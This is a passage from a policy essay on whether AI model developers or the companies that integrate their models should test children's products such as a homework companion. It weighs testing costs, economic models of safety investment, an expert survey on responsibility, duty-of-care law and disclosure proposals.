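OpenAI and Anthropic give integrators duties on the grounds that integrators know their users best. The homework company also chose to sell to children and profits from it. Some independent experts agree with the developers, at least for certain risks. In a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one respondent argued that the company deploying a model is primarily responsible for privacy, because it chooses the supplier, decides how long to keep messages and makes the promises to users.

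An integrator can also fix a problem without affecting anyone else's product. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, point out that a model altered so that it never produces racist language may be unable to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning homes. Similarly, a model that refuses to discuss diets would be safer for a 12-year-old but useless to a dietitian.

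But a company that knows its users may still lack the means to protect them. *Mapping AI Policy* acknowledges that companies further down the chain may lack the resources or incentives to enforce safeguards. The argument that a developer cannot foresee every use is much stronger for some users than for others. A developer might well not think of a farmer who asks a support line about pesticides, but it can know that children will use products built on its model even if it doesn't foresee a specific product, such as a talking plush owl.

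### The case for the developer

The main practical argument for placing the duty on the developer is that one fix to the model can protect the users of every product that adopts the corrected version, while an integrator's filter protects only that integrator's users. A small integrator may also struggle to pay for thousands of test conversations each time the model changes.

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey (2024) argues that developers may be liable for harm from products built on their models, partly because a component's maker can be in the best position to ensure safety. She cites *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a turbine's maker could be responsible for failing to warn about the danger from asbestos parts that another manufacturer added later. Sharkey compares the turbine to an AI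 model that customers fine-tune on illegal images.

The comparison could also help developers. The Court reasoned that the maker of the main product is often better placed than the maker of a part to warn about the combination. A developer could argue that the teddy bear is the main product and the model inside it is only a part.

Sharkey's comparison with medicines also shows the limits of testing by the developer. Even after careful trials, new risks almost always appear once a larger and more diverse population takes a drug, so drug makers must keep looking for risks after approval. A developer's tests would miss risks in the same way, and they could not cover a distress filter that the homework company has not yet written. If the customer uses Zero Data Retention, the developer would also have difficulty looking for risks after deployment.

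### Two hundred companies and one hazard

Suppose 200 companies build children's products on the same model, and the model sometimes explains to a child how to light matches. The fault is in the model, so it occurs at the same rate in every product. Each test conversation costs €2, including the time spent checking the answers.

| Who tests | Conversations | Total cost | What a test with no failures rules out, with 95% confidence |
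|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 companies, thoroughly | 3,000 each | €1,200,000 | A failure rate above 0.1% |
| All 200 companies, on a small budget | 300 each | €120,000 | A failure rate above 1% |
| The developer, once | 30,000 | €60,000 | A failure rate above 0.01% |

The developer's single test is ten times as sensitive as a thorough test by one company and costs a twentieth of what the 200 companies would spend together. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, a company with the small budget, which runs 300 conversations, has a 55% chance of seeing no failures (0.998³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). About 110 of the 200 companies would therefore honestly conclude that they had found no problem. The other 90 would find it but might not tell anyone. The developer would expect to see about 60 failures in its single test.

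For this hazard, the developer is clearly the least-cost avoider. Other hazards arise in the product, so the developer's test would miss them.

| Hazard | Where it arises | What each company still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| The model explains matches to a user it knows is 8 | The model | A shorter check with its own instructions and filters |
| An instruction to stay cheerful makes the model brush off an unhappy child | The system prompt | Distressed messages, with the final instructions |
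| A misspelt message gets past the distress filter | The filter | Messages written the way its users write |
| A toy mishears a small child | The microphone and speech software | Recordings of children's speech |
| A child becomes dependent on the owl's personality | The design of the product | Use over weeks or months |

Suppose each company runs 500 conversations to check that its own instructions have not undone the developer's work on matches. These checks and the developer's test together cost €260,000, less than a quarter of the cost of 200 thorough tests. But 500 conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, so most of the saving depends on the developer's result holding for the finished products. The hazards in the other rows need separate tests, which nobody can share unless the products are very similar.

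### Why the developer might not run the test

According to the Coase theorem, who is liable doesn't affect efficiency if the parties can bargain easily. The 200 companies could each pay the developer €300 to run the shared test, instead of each spending €6,000 on separate tests. In practice, they may not know of each other, many compete, and each would prefer the others to pay.

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models this problem with one developer that sells access to several competing companies. The developer can spend money on safety, which helps all its customers, before negotiating a fee with each. Because it receives only part of the benefit, it may spend too little.

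Two quantities determine the size of the shortfall when customers pay by subscription and also do some safety work themselves. One is the developer's bargaining power, φ, and the other is ρ, which measures how well its safety data carries over to customers' products. Both lie between 0 and 1. From Tsoy's formulas, the developer's investment as a share of the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit is:

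φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

If both quantities are one half, the developer invests only a quarter of what would be best for the industry. In the model, the customers make up for this by doing more safety work themselves, so their products are just as safe. But the industry pays more for that safety, because each customer pays separately for work the developer could have done once for all of them.

Tsoy also finds that competition generally makes customers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. This result assumes that accidents cost customers money through fines or a damaged reputation, but a homework company may lose nothing when its companion gives an unhappy pupil a useless answer. The model also treats all customers as alike, so it doesn't cover what happens to a group that only one customer serves.

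### Many hands and the case for both

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that when many people contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. He called this the "problem of many hands". The same can happen with the homework companion. The developer tests its model mostly on adults, the company relies on the developer's system card, the school relies on the company, and parents rely on the school. Each has some reason to trust the one before, but nobody has tested the companion with an unhappy 12-year-old.

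If only one company has a duty, the other has less reason to use what it knows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties could each reduce a harm, exempting any of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in preventing it. The homework company knows who its pupils are, and the developer knows how its model has failed before. The dispute over Article 25 of the AI Act shows that companies do not always want to share such knowledge.

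However, a duty on both companies can make the problem of many hands worse. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared among many actors ends up with none of them. The homework company and the developer could each point to the other's tests.

Lawmakers could reduce this risk by giving each company its own task. The developer would test the model for use by children in general and publish the results, and the integrator would test its own instructions, filters and alerts. If nobody had tested the filter, the integrator would clearly be responsible. Some failures come from the way the model and the instructions interact. The integrator is the most natural one to hold responsible for these, because only it can test the finished product before release, though it would still need the developer's help to fix them.

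### What 272 experts answered

Saeri and colleagues, whose core team is mostly at MIT, asked 272 experts from 37 countries which actors should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see the group's answers and reasons after each round and can revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The experts rated seven types of actor for each risk within their expertise, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

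Developers of general models received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same ratings for most of them. Companies that deploy AI in products received moderate to high ratings for many risks. The public, whom the experts considered among the most vulnerable, mostly received 2 or 3. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, calls this a "responsibility gap" and concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough.

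The survey is decent evidence that experts do not want developers to leave everything to their customers, but weaker evidence about who should test a children's product. The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a rating of 5 could mean that developers ought to act or merely that they can. The homework company could also fit two of the survey's categories, deployers and developers of specialised AI. Many of the 24 risks, such as weapons and the concentration of power, have little to do with the company's product.

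One respondent thought that others had overrated what developers can do about misleading information. Large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both develop models and run their own chatbots, so people can easily mistake the control these companies have over their own products for control they have as developers. The same objection applies to children's safety, since age checks and parental alerts in ChatGPT don't protect a pupil who uses the homework companion. Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about responsibility largely a matter of values, which more data would not resolve.

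### Asking integrators about their users

The easiest proposal to carry out is for developers to ask new customers who will use the products they build. Only Anthropic asked whether PIRG was building for minors. Developers could also ask about users' ages, languages and health conditions, which would take customers a few minutes to answer. A company that ticked "under 13" could automatically receive the developer's assessment results for children and a set of test conversations to run on its own product.

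However, a developer that asks voluntarily takes a legal risk, because some US claims require actual knowledge, which the answers could provide. A law that required every developer to ask would put them all in the same position. It would also have to specify what a developer must do with the answers, or developers might collect the forms and never act on them.

### Disclosure and evaluation by both companies

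Raman and colleagues propose separate duties for developers and integrators. Developers would disclose which companies they supply, and would study how their training decisions affect different groups. If they could not afford the research, they would release enough information for outsiders to do it. Integrators would disclose which groups use their products and for what purpose, and how the system adapts to each user. They would also test the product before and after release, using both invented and real data and both internal and outside evaluators.

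These proposals are about fairness, but they would also help with safety. If 200 companies disclosed that children used their products, a regulator could see that one fault in a model might affect all of those products. A parent could also find out which model was inside a toy.

Loss of privacy would be the most serious drawback. The homework company would have to learn which pupils have dyslexia to report how well the companion serves them. Raman and colleagues warn that such records can be dangerous for some people, such as non-citizens. They suggest collecting as little data as possible, storing it separately and showing it only to auditors or authorities. They also want to avoid overburdening small companies, but a small company can have very vulnerable users. An exemption based on the type of user would protect those people better than one based on the number of employees.

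### A statutory duty of care

A duty of care requires a company to act with reasonable caution but doesn't list every precaution. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive defined it as a legal standard of conduct for avoiding damage to interests such as life, property and fundamental rights. Following common practice is not always enough. In 1932, a US court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, even though many other tugboats also lacked one. The court reached this decision partly because a receiver was cheap. Likewise, a toymaker could not safely defend its failure to test its toys by saying that its competitors don't test theirs.

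US courts sometimes use a formula from the judge Learned Hand to decide whether a company was careless. It was if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the homework company could run a €6,000 test that would lower the chance of a €600,000 injury by two percentage points. The expected saving is €12,000, so the company should run the test. If a €60,000 test by the developer had the same effect in all 200 products, the expected saving would be €2.4 million, or 40 times the cost. Once the developer has run its test, the company's own test for the same hazard may prevent too little extra harm to be worth €6,000. What is reasonable for one company therefore depends on what the other has already done.

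The probability of harm, P, is unknown for a group that nobody has tested. Schäfer and Schönenberger observe that courts find it very difficult to identify the efficient level of care, whereas strict liability leaves the company to work it out. Ramakrishnan (2026) considers liability after harm inadequate on its own, and partly perverse, because society relies on developers to discover the risks of their models. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check the developers' work in advance.

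Lawmakers would also need to decide who owes the duty and for what kinds of injury. In a model bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) defines a "deployer" as anyone who "uses, operates, integrates, or makes available" a frontier model, even for their own use. Read literally, this definition includes the homework company, the school and the pupil. According to an essay in The ALI Adviser, US courts should extend the duty of care to emotional harm when a model behaves in a way that would violate important laws or norms if it were human. This might help a pupil whom the companion had viciously insulted, but probably not one who had received a cheerful hint about fractions.

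### Stating whom a model was tested for

Developers could also publish a table of the groups they tested, with the age range, language, number of conversations, failure rate and system prompt for each. The entries marked "not tested" might be the most useful. A homework company in Poland would see, without searching a card of more than 200 pages, that there were no results for Polish-speaking 12-year-olds.

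Requiring a developer to list which groups it has tested its model on would add little work, since the developer would only be reporting what it had already done. But a developer might use "not tested" as a disclaimer and leave a group untested for years, and an integrator might treat "tested" as permission to skip its own checks. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether marking a group "not tested" releases the developer from responsibility, because if it does, the cheapest way to comply is to test nobody.

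### The risk that developers refuse to serve vulnerable groups

A stricter duty could also lead developers to ban products for vulnerable people, as Google already does for children in its Gemini API terms. Schäfer and Schönenberger report that many manufacturers left their markets when liability insurance became very expensive. In Tsoy's model, overly strict safety rules can drive the developer out of the market or make customers stop using its AI model.

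Suppose a developer earns €3 a year from each pupil who uses the homework companion and expects to pay €4 in compensation. It would rather not serve these pupils, even if each family values the companion at €60 more than it pays. Charging €2 more per pupil for children's products would leave both sides better off, but the developer would have to ask its customers which products are for children.

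A ban might not keep vulnerable people away from AI. Some children would lie about their age to use products for adults, and some toymakers would switch to open-weight models, which no developer can monitor. The people most likely to lose out are those whom careful companies would have served well, such as a dyslexic pupil who needs a patient explanation or an isolated older man who likes to talk in the evening.

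Lawmakers could make refusal less attractive by requiring developers to test for foreseeable users unless they effectively enforce their bans. Lawmakers could also reward testing. In the US, a drug company can receive six extra months of market exclusivity for studying its drug in children at the regulator's request. A developer that tested its model on a neglected group could receive public funding or some protection from liability for that group. Protection from liability would cost the government less, but an injured user might receive less compensation.
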